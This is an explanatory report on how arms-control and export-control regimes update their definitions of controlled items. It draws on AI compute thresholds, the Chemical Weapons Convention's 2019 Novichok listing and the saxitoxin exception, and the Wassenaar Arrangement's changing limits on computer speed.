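# Delegating updates of controlled-item definitions to technical bodies

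## Why definitions of controlled items go out of date, and how treaties provide for changing them

International agreements that restrict a technology have to specify what they restrict. Governments have concluded such agreements on chemical weapons, nuclear material, missiles, ozone-depleting gases and narcotic drugs, and researchers have drafted similar ones for artificial intelligence. Customs officers and inspectors need something more specific than a general prohibition to check a shipment or a building against, so negotiators list the controlled items. These are the substances, devices, software or activities that the agreement bans, limits, or makes subject to declaration or licensing. Where the restriction is a matter of degree, negotiators set a number instead, such as a quantity, range or processing speed.

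A list of controlled items goes out of date when someone makes or notices an item that is not on it. For example, the Novichok nerve agents were absent from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention until its members added them. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants began with 12 substances, and its parties had added 20 more by the time of *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements. A numerical limit also goes out of date, though less visibly, as technical progress changes what people can do without exceeding it.

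### How a fixed number changes its meaning

Rules on artificial intelligence offer a clear example of a number that goes out of date. Developers train a model on large amounts of data using specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, whereas a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of chip performance, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP.

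Lawmakers choose this quantity because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can verify it afterwards, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are detectable because they need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, and that governments can deny people access to the chips.

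Compute, however, is only a proxy for the real concern, which is what a model can do. The capability that a given amount of compute yields, called algorithmic efficiency, rises as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this growth both as the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and as the rise in capability on a fixed compute budget. The rise on a fixed budget makes a compute ceiling less effective over time, because developers can train more capable models without exceeding it.

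Suppose that efficiency doubles every d months and that an agreement sets a ceiling of C FLOP. After t months, a developer who trains exactly at the ceiling can build a model that would originally have needed

C × 2^(t/d) FLOP.

With d = 8 and t = 24 there are three doublings, so the factor is 8. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP then allows models that would have required 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed. To maintain the original limit on capability, the parties would have to divide the ceiling by 8, to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit on the number of chips weakens in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

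The eight months in this example are close to the doubling time implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of a threefold gain per year. Later estimates vary widely. The newest, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), pools four measurements to get a gain of about 2.5 times a year, which implies a doubling time of about nine months, with a range of 4 to 20. It is an imperfect fit for a ceiling on training because it rests mainly on inference, the computation needed to run a finished model, with three training-side figures as a cross-check. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers training compute and gives a best guess of 10 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts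 the expected gain at about 20 times a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time d, in months | Factor after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 9 (4 to 20) | 6 (2 to 57) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 (2 to 12) | 100 (4 to 2,500) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 2.8 (1.6 to 12) | 400 (4 to 40,000) |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, and some of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI also points out that existing estimates largely miss post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run.

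There may also be no single d, because the gains depend on the scale of training, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). For small runs of 10^16 FLOP, progress may have amounted to only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated for a decade. Most of the gain the paper measured at 2023 compute levels came from a single change, the move to the Transformer architecture. If this is right, a high ceiling loses its effect faster than a low one, and may do so in jumps.

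An agreement needs someone to review the evidence from time to time. Negotiators could avoid later decisions by writing a schedule of automatic cuts into the text, but they would have to choose d in advance. If they assumed nine months and the true figure were 3.6 months, the ceiling would be too high by a factor of about 16 after two years.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the rule's purpose, which measurements of efficiency cannot settle. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the later total at more than 200. A regulator who wants to supervise a few leading developers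 would therefore raise the threshold over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) instead considers a prohibition on training dangerous models, and concludes that governments must lower the threshold whenever such models can be trained below it. He adds that the method would probably fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train them.

The rule for counting training compute can also go out of date. There is no agreed standard for measuring it, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long initial phase of training on broad data. Many techniques that developers apply afterwards improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. If developers shift effort to those techniques, a definition limited to pre-training will cover less of what makes a model capable,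 even if the threshold stays the same.

### Amendment and technical change

Drafters usually put the lasting obligations in the body of a treaty and the lists and numbers in annexes, schedules or protocols. An annex is normally as binding as the main text, but the procedure for changing it is often different.

An amendment changes the treaty itself and normally binds states only after they ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, warns that states in the same treaty end up under different rules when only some of them accept an amendment. A technical change alters an annex, list or number through a shorter procedure that the treaty provides, without ratification.

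The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets out both procedures in a single article. An amendment needs a special conference, a vote in favour by a majority of all parties with none against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. Only administrative or technical changes to specified parts of the treaty's protocol and its annexes can take a shorter route. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used either route, but the text of the shorter one shows the four steps that such procedures share.

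1. **Proposal.** Any party may send a proposed change to the Director-General, the head of the treaty's organisation, who circulates it.
2. **Assessment.** The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences for the treaty. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, examines the proposal, including whether it really is technical, and issues a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it.
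3. **Decision.** If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change stands approved. If the Council recommends rejection and nobody objects to that, the proposal fails. An objection in either case sends the matter to the full conference of the parties at its next session.
4. **Entry into force.** An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council or the conference sets a different period.

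Without an objection, the process takes about a year. The judgement in the second step that a change is technical determines whether the change needs ratification, so states that dislike a proposal have a reason to dispute that judgement.

Treaties do not always treat a change to an annex as technical. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, parties can change most annexes by a short procedure, and any new annex may contain only lists, forms and other descriptive material. But Annex A, which names the greenhouse gases, and Annex B, which contains each country's emissions target, can be changed only by the full amendment procedure, and a change to Annex B also needs the written consent of the country concerned. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism combines the two approaches. An addition to its annex counts as adopted unless a third of the parties object within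 180 days, but it binds only the states that ratify it, and only after 22 have done so, so it can take as long to enter into force as any amendment.

### Decision rules

Consensus means adoption without formal objection, so any one participant can block a change. This protects every state from obligations it does not want, but it also lets the most reluctant state determine how quickly changes are made. Under a majority rule, a fixed share of the votes is enough. Many treaties require parties to seek consensus first and allow a vote only if that fails. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol, for example, may then adopt an annex by a three-fourths majority of those present and voting.

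Under a no-objection rule, a change takes effect unless a state objects within a set time, so governments do not have to act on changes they do not mind. The effect of an objection varies between treaties. Under the test-ban treaty, a single objection moves the decision to the conference, whereas under the terrorism-financing convention, a third of the parties must object to stop adoption. The Council of Europe's *Legal co-operation* describes a stricter form, in which one state's objection keeps a text out of force for every state until the objecting state ratifies it. The Council of Europe has used a similar procedure to amend technical appendices.

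An opt-out lets an objecting state exempt itself from a change that binds the other parties. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol have six months to give notice that they do not accept an annex change, and they can withdraw the notice later. Opt-outs make changes easier to adopt, because being outvoted does a state little harm, but they also leave parties following different rules. When *Treaty Amendment Procedures* was published, Australia had accepted none of the 20 substances added to the Stockholm Convention, India had accepted eight, and China 11. The survey gives the example of a treaty with six parties, which form 15 pairs of states with obligations to each other. If one party opts out, the old rule still governs five of those pairs; if two do, it governs nine. This is a serious drawback for an agreement in which each state's restraint depends on that of its rivals.

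*Treaty Amendment Procedures* also shows how often states choose each design, based on 491 procedures for change found in 691 environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. More than half of these procedures give every state a veto at some stage. Another 39 per cent allow adoption by majority and let unwilling states stay outside the change, which is the most common design for annexes. Only 6 per cent bind every party that remains in the treaty.

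Treaties with a majority rule and an opt-out had changed most often, 2.75 times on average, compared with 0.87 times for treaties that require all parties to consent and 0.10 times for treaties with no procedure for changes. The rule may not be the cause, because treaties with majority rules also have many more members and may cover different subjects. The survey also found that treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to require everyone's consent, which is relevant to arms and technology agreements.

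### Three degrees of delegated power

People use the word "delegation" for very different amounts of authority. In the weakest form, a technical body studies a proposal and advises states, which can disregard the advice. The Director-General's evaluation under the test-ban treaty is advice of this kind.

A body has the power to decide subject to veto when its conclusion takes effect unless someone entitled to object does so in time. The test-ban treaty's Executive Council has this power. The extent of the power depends on who may object and how many objections are needed. A Council that any one state can block is far weaker than one that only a third of the members together can block.

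A body has the power to decide alone when its decision changes what states must do and no state can block it or escape it except by leaving the agreement. Treaties rarely give a technical body this power. Scholars who looked for true delegation in treaty amendment rules found few cases, if any. They mostly found pooling, in which states vote together in a body of their own representatives. Even pooled decisions seldom bind a state that disagrees. Only 16 of the 491 environmental procedures could bind an unwilling state that stays in the treaty, and these mostly concern minor matters. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, two-thirds of the parties can bind the rest only if the amendment creates no new obligations.

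These differing procedures can be compared by asking who may propose a change, who assesses it and on what evidence, who decides and by which rule, how long the change takes to become binding, and what happens if the participants cannot agree. Under the test-ban, Kyoto and terrorism-financing procedures, the old list or number remains in force if there is no agreement. States that benefit from an outdated definition can therefore keep it simply by withholding their agreement.

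## How Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have used a procedure for technical changes that is almost identical to the test-ban treaty's. The convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. In March 2018 an attacker in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In November 2019 the parties decided to add the Novichoks to the convention's schedules.

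### What the schedules do

The convention's lists are three schedules in an annex. Part A of each schedule contains toxic chemicals, and part B contains precursors, the substances used to make them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* also gives criteria that states must take into account when considering where a chemical belongs.

| Schedule | Reasons for listing | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | History as a chemical weapon, or a high risk, for example because the structure is close to that of a listed agent | Little or none |
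| 2 | Significant risk, because of toxicity or a role in making other listed chemicals | Some, but no production in large commercial quantities |
| 3 | History as a chemical weapon, or another risk to the convention | Possible production in large commercial quantities |

Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are all on Schedule 1.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention permits and has it in types and quantities that suit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The schedules do not define chemical weapons, as the annex states explicitly. The convention therefore already prohibited the use of the Salisbury agent as a weapon, although the agent was on no schedule.

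Listing a chemical in Schedule 1 adds declaration and inspection requirements. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state must declare the location and technical details of a facility that works with Schedule 1 chemicals. If the facility is new, the declaration is due at least 180 days before operations begin. The state must also report the facility's past and planned activities each year. Inspectors visit the site, and states must notify the OPCW of transfers of these chemicals between countries. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration.

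An out-of-date schedule therefore makes a weapons programme harder to detect, but chemical weapons missing from it are still illegal. Under a compute ceiling alone, by contrast, a developer who trains a dangerous model below the ceiling breaks no rule.

### The procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use a shorter procedure to change provisions in the annexes if the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. A few provisions are excluded, including the rules on challenge inspections, which a state can demand of another state it suspects of a breach, and two sections of the annex on confidentiality. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals, by contrast, must be made through the shorter procedure. This leaves less room to dispute whether a change is really technical, although the states that decide on a proposal still have to confirm that it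 is.

Only a party to the convention can propose a change. The steps and deadlines match those of the test-ban treaty. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and parties have 90 days to object to it. An approved change takes effect after 180 days.

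If a party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a vote, decides the proposal as a matter of substance. Article VIII of the convention requires the parties to seek consensus first on such matters. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to allow more negotiation, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. The change binds all parties, and none can opt out.

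One state can delay a change to the schedules but cannot block it alone. A full amendment fails if even one party votes against it, as under the test-ban treaty. Some draft AI agreements cite Article XV as a model.

### Why the Novichoks were not on the list

Western governments knew of the Novichoks by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they did not try to include the agents in the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. A public list has to describe what it controls, so listing the agents would have told other states and terrorists what to look for. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published chemical structures in a book in the late 2000s. Russia has consistently denied researching or producing the agents.

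The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is a group of experts who advise the Director-General on science and technology. The board considered the reports about new nerve agents in 2011, according to Kelle's 2022 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. The board had no information to confirm the reports, and no state proposed listing the agents.

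On 4 March 2018 an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in Salisbury. On 30 June two people in nearby Amesbury were exposed to the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity. It was not then on any of the Convention's schedules. The United Kingdom accused Russia of the attack, and Russia rejected the accusation.

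Guatemala was the first state to raise the possibility of changing the schedules, at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. Kelle remarks that these states did not fully appreciate that only a formal proposal from a party could start the process. Such a proposal came more than six months after the attack.

Meanwhile, the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for a report on new types of nerve agent. The board reviewed published literature and patents, which gave conflicting structures and contained no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection. It found no commercial source or peaceful use for any of the chemicals it examined, which was relevant to the criteria for Schedule 1. In early July it recommended that states consider whether to change the schedules, and urged them to share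 what they knew.

The board depended on the parties' willingness to provide information. The Director-General had asked all of them for it, but only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It supplied publications and patents that had featured in political statements alleging that Western states might have invented the agents. According to Kelle, the documents could not support that allegation.

The board thus has the weakest of the three degrees of delegated power. It can assess evidence and recommend action, but it cannot propose a listing, vote on one or require a government to hand over data. The governments with the best information on the Novichoks had reasons to keep it secret, which also limited the quality of the board's advice.

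### The two proposals

On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. They defined each family by a common molecular core and four attached groups that can vary, each with up to ten carbon atoms.

Kelle's calculation shows how much a definition of this kind covers. There are 879 possible groups if ring-shaped ones are left out. Two of the four positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, which makes 880 options for each. The other two positions are interchangeable, so they offer 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 different pairs. The number of structures is therefore

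880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11.

With rings and salts included, there is no theoretical limit to the number of chemicals the definition covers. This breadth is useful because a chemist who makes a small change to a listed agent usually ends up with another listed agent. Russia criticised the proposal, saying that it might cover substances of relatively low toxicity and that two families might still not be comprehensive.

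Russia submitted its own proposal on 29 November 2018. It consisted of five elements:

- Two elements covered a small part of the families in the joint proposal, only seven chemicals in the final version.
- A third contained a single Novichok agent from outside those families.
- A fourth contained two families of carbamates. These are chemically unrelated to the Novichoks but interfere with the same enzyme in the nervous system. The United States had researched them as weapons during the Cold War but never developed them into weapons.
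- The fifth contained 14 further chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

The OPCW did not publish the details of the proposed listings. The details became public in August 2019, when the US Department of Commerce asked companies how the listings would affect them.

### From evaluation to adoption

The Director-General evaluated the joint proposal on 14 December 2018 and found no obstacle to listing the two families. A month later, the Executive Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not oppose the decision.

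According to the evaluation of the Russian proposal, the 14 chemicals in the fifth element did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Council members saw no obstacle to the other four elements, but Russia had submitted all five as a package. The Council rejected the package on 25 February 2019.

On 9 April, five days before the period for the joint proposal would have ended, Russia objected to its adoption and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

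On 30 April Russia invited the three sponsors of the joint proposal to talks on merging it with Russia's own proposal. The sponsors consulted with Russia but refused the merger and insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth element, which by then was unlikely to win support. On 27 November the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the modified Russian proposal by consensus. These were formally two decisions, but Kelle reports that the chair adopted both with one stroke of the gavel.

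The table draws on Kelle's account, the OPCW's notice of entry into force, and the dates in the decisions, as printed in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

| Date | Step | Days since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit the joint proposal | 0 |
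| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its proposal | 44 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Executive Council rejects the Russian proposal | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a modified proposal | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
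| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes take effect | 600 |

Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019. With prompt notification, it would have taken effect in October, about 360 days after its submission. The objection therefore added about 240 days, mainly because the Conference meets only once a year. The ordinary procedure accounted for the other 360 days, half of which were the waiting period before entry into force.

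### The new entries and the missing precursors

The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) contains four new entries, all in part A, the list of toxic chemicals.

| Entry | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A large family of Novichok agents | Joint proposal, with an example from Russia's narrower version |
| 14 | A second large family, to which the Salisbury agent reportedly belongs | Joint proposal, with examples from Russia's narrower version |
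| 15 | One further Novichok agent | Russian proposal |
| 16 | Two families of carbamates | Russian proposal |

Neither proposal included precursors. Part B of Schedule 1 still has the same four entries, none specific to the Novichoks, so the change created no new duty to declare precursors of the newly listed agents. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries whose politically binding list can change faster, has added Novichok precursors to its controls.

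The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 84 individual chemicals as newly added to Schedule 1 under the four entries. Some members of the new families had been under partial control since 1997 because they fit a broad family entry in part B of Schedule 2, but the Salisbury agent did not.

Broad entries can also be hard to apply. A chemist can compare a molecule with the description of a chemical family, but Kelle points out that this is likely to be impractical for the officials who do most of the checking. Software could do the comparison for them if someone develops tools that non-chemists can use and the parties accept the results.

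The listing also revealed that the convention has no express rules on declaring facilities that were already working with a chemical when it was added to the schedules. The Technical Secretariat addressed this in its January 2020 guidance, which distinguished four situations, depending on whether a state had already declared the facility and whether work with the newly listed chemicals had begun. States with an undeclared facility already doing such work had until 2 October 2020 to declare it.

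This obligation did not cover facilities that states had dismantled before the change took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz cite the institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. If it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries. A long interval between a proposal and its entry into force gives states time to prepare, but it also lets them remove what they would otherwise have to declare.

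States then had to put the changes into their own laws. Under the convention, the changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, but the Canada Treaty Series gives 5 February 2021 as the effective date for Canada, one of the three original sponsors.

### The earlier change for saxitoxin

The Novichok listing was the first change to the schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz describe it as the first modification of the treaty, but the parties had already changed another annex in 1999 to make it easier to send small quantities of saxitoxin between countries.

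Some marine plankton produce saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish. It is on Schedule 1, but laboratories need it to calibrate the standard test for contaminated shellfish. The convention required states to notify the OPCW 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that deliveries that once took days could now take six to eight weeks. Outbreaks are unpredictable, and more than 30 countries had monitoring programmes that relied on the test. The amounts shipped were far below a lethal dose for one person.

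Scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the 30-day notice period put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet the urgent needs. The parties then added a paragraph to the verification annex that exempts some transfers from the notice period. According to a summary by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade, it covers transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes.

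The change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), 13 months after the seminar. Finland had timed its new law for the same day, but several other states were still changing theirs in January 2000. The saxitoxin change relaxed a rule, had a clear public health benefit and threatened no state's security. Even so, getting from the scientists' warning to a working exception took about as long as the procedure takes when nobody objects and each stage uses its full time limit.

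### How adaptable the schedules are

After the Conference adopted the Novichok listing, Director-General Fernando Arias said that it demonstrated the convention's adaptability to changing threats. There is good evidence for this. Russia joined the consensus even though it was accused of the Salisbury attack and the OPCW was deeply divided over both Salisbury and the use of chemical weapons in Syria. The changes bound every party without ratification, whereas the amendment procedure would have let Russia defeat the joint proposal with one vote.

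By October 2018, the convention had been in force for 21 years, and throughout that time some of its members knew that the schedules omitted a class of nerve agents. Mirzayanov's book had been available for about a decade. No member proposed adding the agents until after an assassination attempt and a death. Article XV sets a deadline for each step after a proposal, but it does not oblige anyone to make one. Shorter deadlines would have cut some months from the 600 days that followed the proposal, but they would not have led to an earlier proposal.

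The listing was also partly the result of a political trade. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia dropped its resistance to the joint proposal after other states accepted Russia's own proposal. However, the Director-General's evaluations limited what the two sides could trade. The four elements Russia kept had passed the technical assessment, and the one it gave up had failed. The voting rule probably helped too, because Russia knew the Conference could adopt the joint proposal without its agreement. The consensus made a vote unnecessary, so nobody knows whether two-thirds of the parties would have voted for the joint proposal.

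The new entries soon proved incomplete. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing the whole family to which entry 15 belongs, along with a related family that the schedules omitted. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was on no schedule. The OPCW reported that the agent's structure combined features of entries 14 and 15. Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals will ever be complete, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion.

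The OPCW can prepare for unlisted agents without changing the schedules. After Salisbury, the Scientific Advisory Board recommended giving inspectors and laboratories the data they need to recognise new nerve agents. The OPCW keeps such data in a central database, and a Validation Group of analytical chemists checks proposed additions before the Executive Council approves them. In November, the OPCW (2025) reported that the group had decided to review about 350 data sets on unscheduled chemicals. These data can help a laboratory identify an agent after an attack, but adding them to the database does not oblige a state to declare the facility that makes the agent.

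## The Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly list revision and its limits on computer speed

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement revise their lists every year, whereas the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to make their first change to its schedules. Members use the arrangement to coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use items (civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses). The 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. The arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

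The arrangement is politically binding. Members promise to control exports of the items on two common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use items, and each implements the lists through its own law. Exporters need a licence for listed items, and each government decides for itself whether to grant one. Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's sales, as CoCom members could.

### From national proposal to national law

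The yearly cycle begins when governments submit proposals to add, reword or remove entries. The Experts Group, technical specialists from the member governments, negotiates the wording at meetings in Vienna. The Plenary, the arrangement's decision-making body, normally meets in December and adopts changes by consensus. A small secretariat supports the work. Every four years, members also review how the whole arrangement functions, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview from an American security organisation.

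The Experts Group is a technical body that assesses proposals and makes recommendations. But its members represent governments, so a state can block a proposal in the group, long before it reaches the Plenary.

Members have agreed on criteria to guide the experts on dual-use items. An item should be a key element in developing or improving military capabilities. The experts also consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be described clearly and objectively. The last criterion favours numerical limits, because a customs officer can compare a number with a data sheet.

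Putting a change into national law takes most of another year. According to the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), the EU's November 2024 list included decisions from 2023. Changes agreed at the December 2024 Plenary applied to EU exporters from 15 November 2025, and those agreed in December 2025 applied from 20 November 2026, more than 11 months later in each case. The new lists are public during this time. In 2025 they were published on 5 December, a day after the Plenary ended, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Buyers can therefore see which items will soon need a licence and order them early.

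### Measuring the speed of a computer

One entry on the dual-use list sets the performance above which a computer needs an export licence. Governments wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign programmes for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and detecting submarines. This early compute threshold has been revised over decades.

Until the mid-2000s, regulators measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figure was theoretical because exporters calculated it from a machine's design instead of timing it on a task. Operations on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and operations on shorter numbers counted for less. For numbers W bits long, the weight was 1/3 + W/96, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one. If several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. Four processors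 of 1,000 MTOPS each thus made a computer of

1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

An exporter could work out a computer's speed before a sale, and an official could check it. But ordinary computers were getting faster so quickly that any fixed limit soon covered machines nobody considered dangerous. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded one of the American limits, and Apple used this in its advertising.

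### When a limit on speed makes sense

In the mid-1990s the US government needed a way to decide how high the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study from Stanford University, proposed a test. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, applied it again three years later. The test rests on three premises, all of which have to be true for the control to be worth having:

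- Some problems important to national security cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without high-performance computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- High-performance computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

The test compares the speed of the fastest computers that a country of concern can get regardless of what exporters do (A) with the lowest speed that a particular military use requires (M). Controlling exports can hinder that use only if M is greater than A. A sensible limit is then at or above A but below M. A limit below A burdens exporters by restricting computers the country can get anyway, while a limit at or above M allows exports of computers fast enough for the military use.

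According to a summary by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, the 1995 study found that military uses were concentrated at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 MTOPS and above. The study also concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become steadily less effective and discredit export controls in general, so about 7,000 was the lowest limit worth enforcing.

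As computers improve, A rises and a limit can hinder fewer and fewer uses. M does not rise, because the computation needed to simulate a given weapon stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. Once A exceeds M for every use of concern, no limit passes the test. Barnett's warning about AI training on a single consumer chip describes the same end point.

A university catalogue entry credits *Building on the Basics*, a study by Goodman and colleagues, with providing much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995 and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan, the other main producer of supercomputers.

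### Who raised the limit, and how fast

In 1993 and 1994 the Clinton administration had already raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Rules that took effect in January 1996 replaced the single limit with four groups of countries. Close allies faced no limit, while exports to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya were practically impossible. The argument over the next six years was mainly about the third group, which included China, India and Russia. The table gives the speed above which computers for these countries needed a US licence.

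| Announced | Civilian buyers, MTOPS | Military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers thus doubled about every 16 months. Clinton announced the first five levels and President George W. Bush the last. Computer manufacturers pressed for the increases because their ordinary business machines kept reaching the limit, and the administration largely agreed. In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (Reinsch, 1998), the Commerce Department's under-secretary for export controls gave a Senate subcommittee the official reasoning. He started from the view that rapid technical progress had undermined control of these computers, whether or not anyone liked it.

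The Wassenaar limit was still 28,000 MTOPS when Bush announced a US limit of 190,000 in January 2002, and members adopted the higher figure only that December. The United States did not have to wait for them because each member decides how to license listed items. Computers between the two figures stayed on the common list, but American rules allowed their sale under a standing exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that the bureau, which administers US export controls, then removed the licence requirement below 190,000 MTOPS on 10 December 2003, except for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

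A politically binding list therefore gives a member that wants looser controls a good deal of freedom before the others agree.

### Congress's waiting period and the auditors' objections

Many members of Congress thought the administration was loosening the controls too quickly. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the country group that included China, India and Russia. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

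The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers from other countries, all potential military uses of machines between the old and new levels, and the effect of those uses on national security. These requirements came close to writing the Stanford test into law. The wait gave Congress time to pass a law against the change, though the change did not need its approval.

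The 180-day wait was long compared with the pace of the technology. The Commerce Department reported in *High Performance Computers* (2002) that the wait delayed part of the August 2000 increase until the following fiscal year. By the time the wait ended in early 2001, Clinton had already announced the next increase, to 85,000. Congress meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days for later changes.

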